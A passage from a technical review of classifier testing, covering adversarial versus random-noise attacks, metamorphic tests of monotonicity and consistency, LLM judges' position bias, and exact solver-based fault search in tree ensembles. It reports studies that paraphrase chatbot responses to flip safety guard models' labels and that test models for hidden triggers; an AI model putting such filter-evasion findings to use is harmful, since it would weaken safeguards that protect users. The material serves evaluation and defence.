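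By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the n components of a step of length 1 add up to 1. If the step's direction is random, each square averages 1/n, so a typical component is about 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two features, 0.20 for 24 and 0.01 for 10,000. Suppose a label flips when an input moves by 0.1 in one particular direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random step typically has about 1% of its length along that direction, so it must be about 10 long to move the input that far.

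Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin conclude in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that purely random stress tests are not sufficient. They cite a result that linear and quadratic classifiers are more robust to random changes than to worst-case changes, by a factor proportional to √n.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, derive a limit on the chance that noise changes a label. They assume that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from the input. If the tester draws noise evenly from a ball of radius δ around the input, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

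½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. They divided the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a network to distinguish each pair. They then tried to flip each image's label by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. This worked for about 90% of the correctly labelled test images in a typical pair. They gave each of those images 2,000 random changes, drawn from balls several times larger than the change that had flipped its label.

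The table compares the theorem's limits with these results. The last column gives medians over pairs of classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

| Noise radius divided by distance to the boundary | Limit per draw, 24 features | Limit per draw, 3,072 features | Vulnerable test images flipped by any of 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | Below 10^−192 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 31% | 3 × 10^−28 | 2.57% |
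| 10 | 44% | 1 in 10 million | 40.57% |

Noise was much less effective than the attack, as the theorem predicts, but it flipped far more images than the limits allow. At ten times the measured distance, 2,000 draws should have flipped at most 0.02% of images. Noise probably flipped more because Sutton and colleagues tried only one direction per image, so the boundary was often closer than the distance they measured. If the true distance were a third of the measured one, the limit in the last row would rise to 9% per draw. Curved boundaries could also have contributed.

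The contrast was sharper on ImageNet, where each image had 150,528 pixel values. The gradient attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images that ResNet50, a standard network, had labelled correctly. Noise with ten times the radius changed the label of only 2.5% of those vulnerable images. For a second network, VGG19, the figures were 97.1% and 1.4%.

Sutton and colleagues show that a gap between the classes makes the weakness harder to find with random noise. In one of their models, each class fills half of a ball, with the flat faces of the two halves facing each other. If the faces touch, many cases lie almost on the boundary, and random noise still flips some labels however many dimensions there are. If a fixed gap separates the faces, the chance of a flip shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, but a small step straight across the gap still changes the label of a typical case. A classifier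 can therefore pass a random-noise test even when its boundary is close to almost every case.

### Do more pixels make images easier to attack?

To isolate the effect of dimension, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Comparisons between image collections cannot isolate this effect, because the pictures differ as well. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and synthetic images that the networks had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks, each on one picture size, using four network designs and four training or defence methods.

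A network's robustness here is the distortion at which gradient attacks succeed on 90% of the correctly labelled images. Between the smallest and largest image sizes, the robustness of the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for synthetic images.

These figures are mean squared changes per pixel value, not total distances. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total distance can rise while the change per value falls. The effect of image size depends on the task. For food, the same type of network was the most robust at every size, and its total distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the synthetic images, one type of network needed 342 times less distortion per pixel at the largest size than at the smallest, and its total distance fell by about two-thirds.

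The food result counts against random testing. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value typically moves an image by 0.1 along any given direction, whatever the image size. That is far short of the 2.0 needed in the small pictures, and even further short of the 5.2 needed in the food images.

The cause of the trend is still uncertain. Some theorems imply that adversarial examples become unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread widely enough over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks very quickly as pictures get larger. With their estimates, one of the main theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, so it doesn't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes mainly from the geometry of the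 data or from the design of the networks.

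## Which rules can a classifier be tested against without labels?

A tester who invents a loan applicant can't look up whether that applicant repaid, and so can't tell whether the classifier's score is right. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of checking whether an output is correct. In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around the problem called metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks the relation between two outputs instead of either output alone. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,309 still knows that −7,309 has the same square. If the program returns different results for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong.

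To test a classifier against a rule, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then compares the outputs for the original and changed inputs. The tester can check millions of these pairs against one rule without any labels. Terragni reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

Four kinds of rule are common for classifiers:

| Rule | What the tester does | What should hold | Example |
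|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raises one feature | The score does not fall | A higher income never lowers the probability of repayment |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant | The label stays the same | An applicant's sex does not affect the loan decision |
| Symmetry | Swaps two items | The answer swaps with them | A grader that prefers essay A to essay B still prefers A when B comes first |
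| Agreement between probabilities | Asks related questions | The answers fit together | "Dog" is never more probable than "animal" |

Justifying these rules takes different amounts of knowledge. Symmetry and agreement between probabilities follow from logic, so a violation is certainly an error. Monotonicity depends on facts about the subject. Invariance depends on a judgement about what is irrelevant. That judgement is easy to make about an applicant's sex but harder to make about the wording of a sentence.

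### Monotonicity testing

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, presented what they describe as the first automatic monotonicity test for classifiers whose inner workings the tester can't see. The idea is to search a simple imitation of the classifier, then check the results on the classifier itself:

1. Collect the classifier's labels for many inputs, 90% of them random and 10% from the training data.
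2. Train a single decision tree to imitate those labels.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas and ask a solver for a counterexample, meaning two inputs that differ only in the monotone features, where the input with the higher values gets the lower label.
4. Produce more candidates by forbidding the values the solver has already used or by reversing the tree's comparisons one at a time.
5. Try each candidate on the real classifier. If one breaks the rule there too, report it and stop.
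6. If none does, add the classifier's labels for the candidates to the tree's training data, refit the tree and return to step 3.

Their worked example is a tree that sets the size of a loan from an applicant's income and current contract length. If the contract is shorter than 10, the applicant gets no loan if they earn less than $30,000 and a high loan otherwise. If the contract is 10 or longer, the loan is medium for incomes below $50,000 and high otherwise. The solver found an applicant who earns $30,000 and gets a high loan with a contract of 9 but only a medium one with a contract of 10. The tree fits all five training cases, but none of them reaches the faulty branch, which covers contracts shorter than 10 and incomes of at least $30,000.

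Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of classifier on ten data sets and tested all 90 models for violations of monotonicity. Their method found violations in 68 models, compared with 58 for adaptive random testing, which spreads random pairs widely over the input space, and 42 for a general-purpose random testing tool. Ten of the 90 models came from LightGBM, a tree-ensemble package that was supposed to keep them monotone. Their method found violations in two of those ten, and neither random method found any.

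Every reported pair breaks the rule on the real classifier, so the search produces no false positives. But it can miss violations, because when the solver finds no counterexample, it has shown only that the tree imitating the classifier follows the rule. The random methods found violations in nine models where the search had found none, so at least 77 of the 90 models broke the rule. All nine came from two data sets on which the classifiers had low accuracy, and Sharma and Wehrheim think the trees imitated these classifiers badly.

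A violation is an error only if the rule is correct, and Sharma and Wehrheim chose the monotone features partly from their own assumptions. For a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, they chose education, weekly working hours, capital gains and age. Age is doubtful because many people earn less after they retire, so an accurate model could break this rule. Eight of the ten logistic regression models also had violations. With two classes, a logistic regression model's score moves in only one direction as a feature rises, so a violation there cannot be a spike and must mean that the direction is wrong in either the model or the rule.

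### What followed

Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) extended the method to other rules in *MLCheck*. The user writes an assumption about the inputs, such as "these two applicants differ only in sex", and an assertion about the outputs, such as "they get the same label". The imitation can be a decision tree or a neural network. The team tested 56 models for discrimination, for broken relations between categories such as "every dog is an animal", and for hidden triggers that force a chosen answer. MLCheck did especially well in hard cases where other tools found no violation.

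Proofs have become practical for models whose structure is known. A tree ensemble that sums its trees' outputs is monotone if each tree is, because adding functions that never decrease gives a function that never decreases. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this to a 100-tree model that predicts sideways ground movement in earthquakes. Checking the whole ensemble took a solver 480 seconds, while checking each tree took less than one second. Checking trees separately can prove that an ensemble is monotone but not that it isn't, because a rise in one tree can make up for a fall in another. For neural networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers can do both.

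The violation rate depends heavily on how the tester chooses the pairs, so it means little unless the tester also states where they came from. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), models without a monotonicity constraint broke the rule on 38.5% to 40.4% of all test pairs, which included pairs from a search for violations. On random pairs alone, the same models broke it on 8.6% to 13.7% of pairs in one data setting and 31.9% to 40.5% in another.

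### The total-probability test

Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, derive a test for classifiers that compare classes two at a time. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ measure how often members of three classes produce a given image, and let R₁₂ = P₂/P₁, R₂₃ = P₃/P₂ and R₁₃ = P₃/P₁. Since P₂ cancels,

R₁₂ × R₂₃ = R₁₃.

Suppose people writing a 2 produce a certain image half as often as people writing a 1, and people writing a 7 produce it a fifth as often as people writing a 2. People writing a 7 must then produce it a tenth as often as people writing a 1. If the three digits are equally common, the probabilities that the image is a 1, a 2 or a 7 are 1/1.6, 0.5/1.6 and 0.1/1.6, or about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, which add up to 1.

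Now suppose that three separate classifiers give R₁₂ = 0.01, R₂₃ = 0.01 and R₁₃ = 1. By the first two ratios, the image is very unlikely to be a 2 and even less likely to be a 7. But the third makes 7 exactly as likely as 1, when it should be 10,000 times less likely. For equally common classes, Patrone and Kearsley's formula gives these probabilities:

- Class 1: 1/(1 + R₁₂ + R₁₃) = 1/2.01 ≈ 0.498
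- Class 2: 1/(1/R₁₂ + 1 + R₂₃) = 1/101.01 ≈ 0.010
- Class 3: 1/(1/R₁₃ + 1/R₂₃ + 1) = 1/102 ≈ 0.010

The sum is about 0.52. The law of total probability requires it to be 1, because the image must belong to one of the classes.

An ordinary network with several classes passes this test automatically, since it scales its probabilities to add up to 1. The test is informative only when separate classifiers make the comparisons. Patrone and Kearsley trained networks to distinguish each pair of the handwritten digits 1, 2 and 7 from MNIST. For each pair they trained 99 versions, setting the first digit's assumed share of the population to 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%.

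The share at which an image's label switches gives the ratio. If the label switches when 1s make up 20% and 2s make up 80%, then 0.2 × P₁ = 0.8 × P₂, so R₁₂ is 0.25. The shares are one percentage point apart, so each ratio is known only to within a range. Patrone and Kearsley rejected an image if no values within the three ranges satisfied the rule.

Patrone and Kearsley rejected 95 of the 18,965 training images as inconsistent, and by their count the classifier had labelled none of the 95 correctly. Many of the rejected images look nothing like a 1, 2 or 7. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also say that no class can meaningfully be assigned to such images, and they may have counted all 95 as wrong for that reason.

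All 3,195 new images in the test set passed, including the 21 that the classifier got wrong. At the training set's rejection rate, about 16 would have failed, and the chance of none failing would be roughly 1 in 10 million. This may be because the separate networks fitted odd training images in conflicting ways. Inconsistency would then be a sign of memorised cases more than of difficult ones.

### Rewording and negation

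Many text classifiers are now language models given an instruction such as "decide whether this review is positive". A typical invariance rule for these classifiers is that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted sentiment (from the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 2026).

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 rules from 44 papers and tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 against 36 of them. The tasks were judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the relation between two things in a text. In about 560,000 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time. The rate was 25% for sentiment and 12% for question answering. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three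 models, at 14%. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

| Change to the text | Expected effect on the answer | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Change capital letters | None | 10% |
| Paraphrase | None | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | None | 19% |
| Add a negation | A different answer | 27% |
| Swap the two sides of a one-way relation, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |

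These rates overstate the number of faults. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real errors. Sometimes the program altered the text too much, as when it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may correctly raise the sentiment score. In other cases both answers were right, as with "son" and "successor" for the relation between two kings. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool.

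Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, though 62% failed in at least six. So a tester who runs each pair once can't tell lasting contradictions from random variation.

### Content filters

A guard model is a classifier that checks a chatbot's responses and blocks unsafe ones. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models by paraphrasing responses and counting how often at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original. A guard model's score is the probability that a response is safe, and the cutoff is 0.5.

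| Score of the original response | Responses with at least one changed label, by model |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or above (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.80% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0.25 or below (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

The many changes in the middle band are unsurprising because those scores are close to the cutoff. Changes in the bottom band are more worrying because the models were confident, but the rates there probably come from few responses, since several are simple fractions such as 1/2, 3/4 and 5/14. Stability in the top band varies with the style of the rewrite. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses in unusual styles, the rate for confidently safe responses rose from 0.25% to 6.5% in one model and from 0.06% to 18.9% in another.

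The results also depend on whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. The same language model generated and filtered them. In a separate check on a public benchmark, slightly over 90% of the pairs it classified as equivalent were highly similar. If each paraphrase independently had a 90% chance of keeping the meaning, a set of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one that changed it.

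It can be hard to judge whether two responses mean the same thing, as one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples shows. A guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to a polite refusal to answer and 0.41 to a refusal to engage in unsafe conversations. The second refusal implies that the user asked for something unsafe, so the two differ slightly in meaning. The 0.41 is still an error because a refusal is harmless either way, but we know that from the content of the response, not from comparing the two scores.

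### Graders and the order of answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge that picks the better of two texts. Swapping the order of the texts doesn't change which one is better. So if one text is better, a judge that picks the first text in both orders, or the second in both, is wrong in one of them. This test needs no paraphrases, so nobody has to check whether two wordings mean the same thing.

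In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, all to about the same length. Four LLM judges then compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders. When a judge had to choose a winner, its two verdicts disagreed on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. Random choices would disagree on 50%.

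The judges also favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first-placed summary in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second-placed one in both. With the article after the summaries, it picked the second-placed summary 3.6 times as often as the first-placed one.

This may explain why other studies differ on which position a judge prefers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose the second position in both orders 273 times and the first position in both orders 27 times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. A judge's position preference therefore can't safely be treated as fixed and corrected by the same amount everywhere.

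Contradictions are more common when the texts are similar in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. The judges could declare a tie.

| Judge | Contradictions, easy version | Contradictions, hard version |
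|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the figures measure disagreement between people as well as the effect of order.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a judge's verdicts form a ranking. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Without using human labels, they counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all 30 verdicts on a question to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If the answers have a true ranking, at least that many verdicts must be wrong. In the hard version, the average was 4.1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat, so at least 14% and 22% of their verdicts were wrong.

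The causes are less clear. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can hardly tell two texts apart. But the order can also change the verdict when a model is able to find a decisive difference. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Claude models had to choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw, and they often chose correctly in only one order. In such cases, when Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, it identified the flaw in its explanation 92% of the time.

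### Consistent and still wrong

A classifier that gives every applicant a score of 0.7 passes every monotonicity and invariance test. *Gimitest* (2026), which applies metamorphic testing to programs that choose actions, describes such rules as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Rules that require the answer to change, such as the negation rule, at least catch a classifier that always gives the same answer.

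Real models can become more consistent by moving towards giving the same answer to everything. Pinneri and Louizos tried training guard models to give all paraphrases of a response their average score. The labels changed less often between paraphrases, but apparently because the models had moved towards calling everything safe, and accuracy on a labelled benchmark fell by about 1%. Zarei and colleagues reduced contradictions by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion separately before deciding, but a judge could also avoid contradictions by always answering "equal".

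Cho and colleagues compared the rules' results with existing labels to measure how many errors the rules miss. The model gave wrong answers to about 37% of the original texts, and the rules flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. When the rules missed an error, the model had usually given a similar wrong answer to the altered text. In a further 11% of all tests, the model's answers broke a rule although its original answer was right, which often means that the altered text exposed an error the labelled data could not reveal.

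Across models, though, more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. For the 13 judges in Feng and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between contradictions and errors on labelled benchmarks was 0.79 to 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the judges identically. Contradictions are therefore useful for comparing judges, but a consistent verdict may still be wrong.

A correct classifier will fail a test based on a false rule. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes screening each rule before use and recording where it applies. A test can then end in "pass", "fail", "outside the rule's domain" or "inconclusive". For example, being underweight is also unhealthy, so a tester could require predicted health risk to rise with weight only above the healthy range. Pairs of inputs below that range would not count for or against the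 classifier.

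## How can the worst fault in a tree ensemble be found exactly?

For a tree ensemble, a solver can cover every possible input and either find the worst fault of a given kind or prove that there isn't one. Random inputs and rule-based tests can find faults but can't rule them out, because they cover only some of the possible inputs.

### A finite number of boxes

A tree ensemble's thresholds cut the input space into a finite number of boxes, and the score is constant within each box. Each box corresponds to a combination of one leaf from every tree. The three trees in the loan model have two leaves each, which makes eight combinations. Two are impossible, because no income is both at most $50,000 and above $50,400. The other six are the terraces in the first section's table. Scoring one applicant from each terrace is enough to find the highest score, the lowest score and the strip with certainty.

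Larger ensembles have too many boxes to score one by one. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) reports that VoTE, a program that lists all the boxes, struggles with data that have many features, such as images. A practical exact search has to rule out large groups of boxes without checking each one.

### Turning trees into constraints

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) introduced the encoding that many later tools build on. The encoding turns the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers.

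The two income trees of the loan model show how the translation works. For an applicant with light debts, the debt tree always contributes 0.50.

1. Each threshold gets a yes/no variable. Let p₁ be 1 if income is at most $50,000 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ be the same for $50,400.
2. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the applicant reaches it and 0 otherwise. The first income tree has leaves a₁ (worth 0.20) and a₂ (0.12), and the second has b₁ (0.14) and b₂ (0.23).
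3. An income of at most $50,000 is also at most $50,400, so p₁ ≤ p₂.
4. The thresholds determine the leaves: a₁ = p₁, a₂ = 1 − p₁, b₁ = p₂ and b₂ = 1 − p₂.
5. The score is 0.50 + 0.20a₁ + 0.12a₂ + 0.14b₁ + 0.23b₂.

| p₁ | p₂ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Up to $50,000 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | $50,000 to $50,400 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | Above $50,400 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible | 0.93 |

The constraint in step 3 excludes the last row. Without the constraint, the solver would report a highest score of 0.93, which no applicant can get.

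In deeper trees, an applicant may never reach a comparison below the root, so the equalities in step 4 become inequalities there. If such a comparison has variable p and leads to leaf l₁ for "yes" and l₂ for "no", the constraint is l₁ ≤ p ≤ 1 − l₂. Reaching l₁ forces p to be 1, and reaching l₂ forces it to be 0. If the applicant reaches neither leaf, this constraint leaves p free.

Kantchelian and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change that flips a label. Suppose an applicant earns $49,000 and gets the loan with a score of 0.84. The smallest change in income that puts the applicant in a given box is

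1,000(1 − p₁) + 400(1 − p₂).

The solver minimises this distance while requiring a score below 0.80. The answer is p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, at a distance of $1,000, so an applicant who earns slightly more than $50,000 is refused.

Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination. The solver first lets the yes/no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a limit that no valid solution can beat. It then splits the problem into two parts, one with a chosen variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each part. If a part's limit is no better than the best solution found so far, the solver discards that part and all the boxes in it.

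Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to compare models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. On 100 test images, the two tree ensembles were the easiest of seven models to fool under each of four distance measures. The encoding is only about as large as the ensemble, but it can take very long to solve. Gurobi had not finished after a day on a 1,000-tree model trained to resist being fooled. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that solving takes up to an hour for a single example, depending on the model's size.

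### Searching for a glitch

Kantchelian and colleagues start from a known input. Chandra and colleagues wrote a program called Vikriti that looks for glitches anywhere on the response surface, so all three inputs are unknown at the start. Vikriti makes three copies of the variables, for x⁻, x and x⁺, and adds three conditions:

- **Order.** The inputs agree on every feature except one, and on that feature x⁻ < x < x⁺.
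- **Oscillation.** The score in the middle is lower than both outer scores or higher than both.
- **Magnitude.** The smaller of the two jumps is at least α times the distance between the outer inputs, where α is the smallest magnitude of interest.

In the loan model, the three copies of (p₁, p₂) are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with scores of 0.84, 0.76 and 0.85. The strip's magnitude is 0.0002 per dollar, so it meets the magnitude condition for any α below that value.

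The oscillation condition that Chandra and colleagues print for the solver is stricter than their definition of a glitch, because it requires the outer inputs to have one label and the middle input the other. Applicants with heavy debts score 0.74, 0.66 and 0.75 on the same three incomes, which is a glitch of about the same size, but the bank refuses all of them, so the label doesn't change. If Vikriti uses the condition as printed, it can't find this glitch, and a result of "no glitch" means only that no glitch flips the label.

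Finding the largest magnitude is harder than finding a glitch above a fixed α, because when α is unknown the constraint multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. Chandra and colleagues give an objective that subtracts α times the width from the smaller jump, and treat α as a variable to optimise. They minimise this objective in the main text and maximise it in the appendix, but neither version gives the largest magnitude. Maximising it, for example, would set α to zero and pick the largest jump regardless of the glitch's width.

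A series of fixed-α searches avoids the problem. The analyst picks a value for α, searches for a glitch at least that steep, and raises α if one exists or lowers it if none does. If each search halves the remaining range of α, twenty searches narrow it about a millionfold. Chandra and colleagues do not say whether Vikriti works this way.

### How hard the search is

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive total from a tree ensemble is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always solved the problem quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. No such method is known. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one.

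Sensitivity to a single feature is NP-hard too. Ahmad and colleagues proved this for trees with up to three comparisons in a row, and Varshney and colleagues extended the result to trees with only one. The second proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of integers add up to a target.

As an example, suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 8. Each integer has its own one-split tree, which contributes that integer if the tree's yes/no feature is on and 0 if it is off. A fourth tree contributes −8.5 if a control feature is off and −7.5 if it is on. The label is positive if the total is above zero.

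| Integers switched on | Their sum | Total, control off | Total, control on | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | −1.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 and 7 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |

The other possible sums (0, 3, 5, 12 and 15) are further from 8, so the control feature can't flip the label there either. The model is sensitive to the control feature only because 3 and 5 add up to exactly 8. If the target were 9, which no subset reaches, the model would not be sensitive to it. A quick exact test for sensitivity would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem. That problem has 8 subsets for 3 integers but more than 10^15 for 50.

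Subset sum is easy when the integers are small, because a program can keep a list of the totals it can reach. One-split ensembles are therefore hard to check only when their leaf values are so precise that this list becomes very long. Rounding the values coarsely makes the search quick but the answer approximate. Varshney and colleagues also prove that one-split ensembles are easy to check exactly if only a few features must stay fixed.

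Chandra and colleagues prove that glitch search is NP-complete for trees with four comparisons in a row. They start from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each letter must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. They turn each clause into two trees that output 1 if the clause holds. A control feature switches on one tree of each pair at low values, the other at high values, and neither in between.

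Suppose there are ten clauses and the "off" zone is 0.95 wide. If some choice satisfies all ten, the score can go from 10 to 0 and back to 10, a glitch with a magnitude of up to 10/0.95, or about 10.5. If no choice does, the magnitude is at most 9/0.95, or about 9.5. Determining whether the model has a glitch above magnitude 10 therefore solves the puzzle.

Glitches are easy to find when every tree has only one split, although sensitivity is still hard to check. Each tree depends on a single feature, so a given change in income moves the total score by the same amount whatever the applicant's debts. A program can therefore scan the thresholds of one feature at a time. This works for glitches in the score, but not if the label also has to flip, because the label depends on all the features. The proof by Chandra and colleagues doesn't settle how hard glitches are to find in trees with two or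 three comparisons in a row.

These are all worst-case results. They imply that some ensembles are too hard for any known exact method, but not that a particular bank's model is.

### Does a glitch need two trees?

The hardness proof for glitches relies on the claim that every glitch involves thresholds from two distinct trees. The section on thin data gave a counterexample, a single tree that splits twice on the same feature.

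The proof in the appendix of Chandra and colleagues shows that one threshold must lie between x⁻ and x and another between x and x⁺, because otherwise two of the inputs would reach the same leaves and get the same score. It does not prove the claim that the two thresholds belong to different trees.

The hardness result still holds, since its proof needs only a threshold on each side of the middle input. Vikriti's search is also unaffected, because none of its constraints requires two trees. But a program that, to save time, compared only thresholds from different trees would miss real glitches.

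Under the corrected claim, a yes/no feature can't have a glitch, because it has only one meaningful threshold, between 0 and 1. This probably explains why Vikriti found glitches in 12 of the 22 features in both ijcnn1 models and none in the other 10. Exactly ten features are always 0 or 1 in the ijcnn1 inputs that Varshney and colleagues print, so apparently every feature that could have a glitch had one.

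The tree-by-tree monotonicity check from *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* can also show that a feature has no glitches, and it is quick enough to try before a full search.

### What Vikriti found

Chandra and colleagues ran Vikriti with Gurobi on 15 models. They scaled the features from 0 to 1 and limited each search to 5,000 seconds. They searched each whole model for its largest glitch, then searched every feature separately for any glitch above magnitude 0.001.

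| Model | Trees | Depth | Largest magnitude found | Time (seconds) | Features with a glitch / without / timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Breast cancer, standard | 4 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Diabetes, robust | 20 | 4 | 0.022 | 1.24 | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| Diabetes, standard | 20 | 5 | 0.112 | 540 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 8 | 0.11 | 401 | 12 / 10 / 0 |
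| ijcnn1, standard | 60 | 8 | 0.12 | 187 | 12 / 10 / 0 |
| Web spam, robust | 100 | 8 | 0.116 | 2,370 | 68 / 7 / 1 |
| Web spam, standard | 100 | 8 | 0.115 | 427 | 98 / 1 / 0 |
| "Binary", robust | 1,000 | 5 | 0.001 | Timed out | 254 / 100 / 21 |
| "Binary", standard | 1,000 | 4 | 0.04 | Timed out | 249 / 106 / 2 |
| Breast cancer, Kaggle data | 60 | 3 | 0.1 | Timed out | 11 / 11 / 0 |
| Bankruptcy | 200 | 5 | 0.26 | Timed out | 16 / 0 / 0 |
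| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 0.154 | 3,656 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Machine failure | 302 | 8 | 0.03 | Timed out | 11 / 5 / 0 |
| Steel plate defects | 500 | 5 | 2.66 | 4,459 | 19 / 2 / 0 |

The single-feature searches found glitches in 771 features, ruled them out in 266 and timed out on 24. The search for the largest glitch finished for ten models and timed out for five. Glitches are common in these models, but many may be tiny, since 0.001 is a very low threshold.

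Searching one feature at a time can succeed where a search over all features fails. Vikriti timed out when it searched all features of the robust "binary" model for a glitch above 0.001, but single-feature searches found such glitches in 254 of the model's features.

Chandra and colleagues say that Vikriti can handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features in most cases, but no model in the table has all three. The two 1,000-tree models have depths of 4 and 5, and the largest model of depth 8 has 302 trees. Size alone predicts running time poorly. The search timed out on a breast-cancer model with 60 shallow trees but finished on the heart-failure model, with 700 deeper trees and only three features.

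The steel model's magnitude of 2.66 stands out, but a small jump could produce it. If the glitch covers a hundredth of the feature's range, its smaller jump is only 0.027. Vikriti adds up leaf values, so this figure is presumably in log-odds, and the probability changes by at most a quarter as much, or less than 0.7 percentage points.

Chandra and colleagues also gave the single-feature questions to Z3, a solver that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. On the standard diabetes model, Z3 took 1,149 seconds on average, compared with 0.78 for Gurobi. Z3 finished searches only on the three breast-cancer and two diabetes models, and timed out on every feature of the other ten.

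### Tools that look for other faults

Verifying robustness is easier because the search covers only inputs near a known one and can ignore every leaf that none of them reaches. Chen and colleagues start with a simple upper limit, the sum of each tree's highest leaf. In the loan model this is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.23 = 0.93, the impossible score from before. Their method then merges trees by listing which leaves can occur together. The two income trees have three possible pairs of leaves, worth 0.34, 0.26 and 0.35, so the limit falls to 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85, the exact maximum.

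If the limit is below the cutoff, no input in the region can get the positive label. In a large ensemble, the number of combinations grows quickly as trees merge, so the method often has to stop early with a higher limit than necessary.

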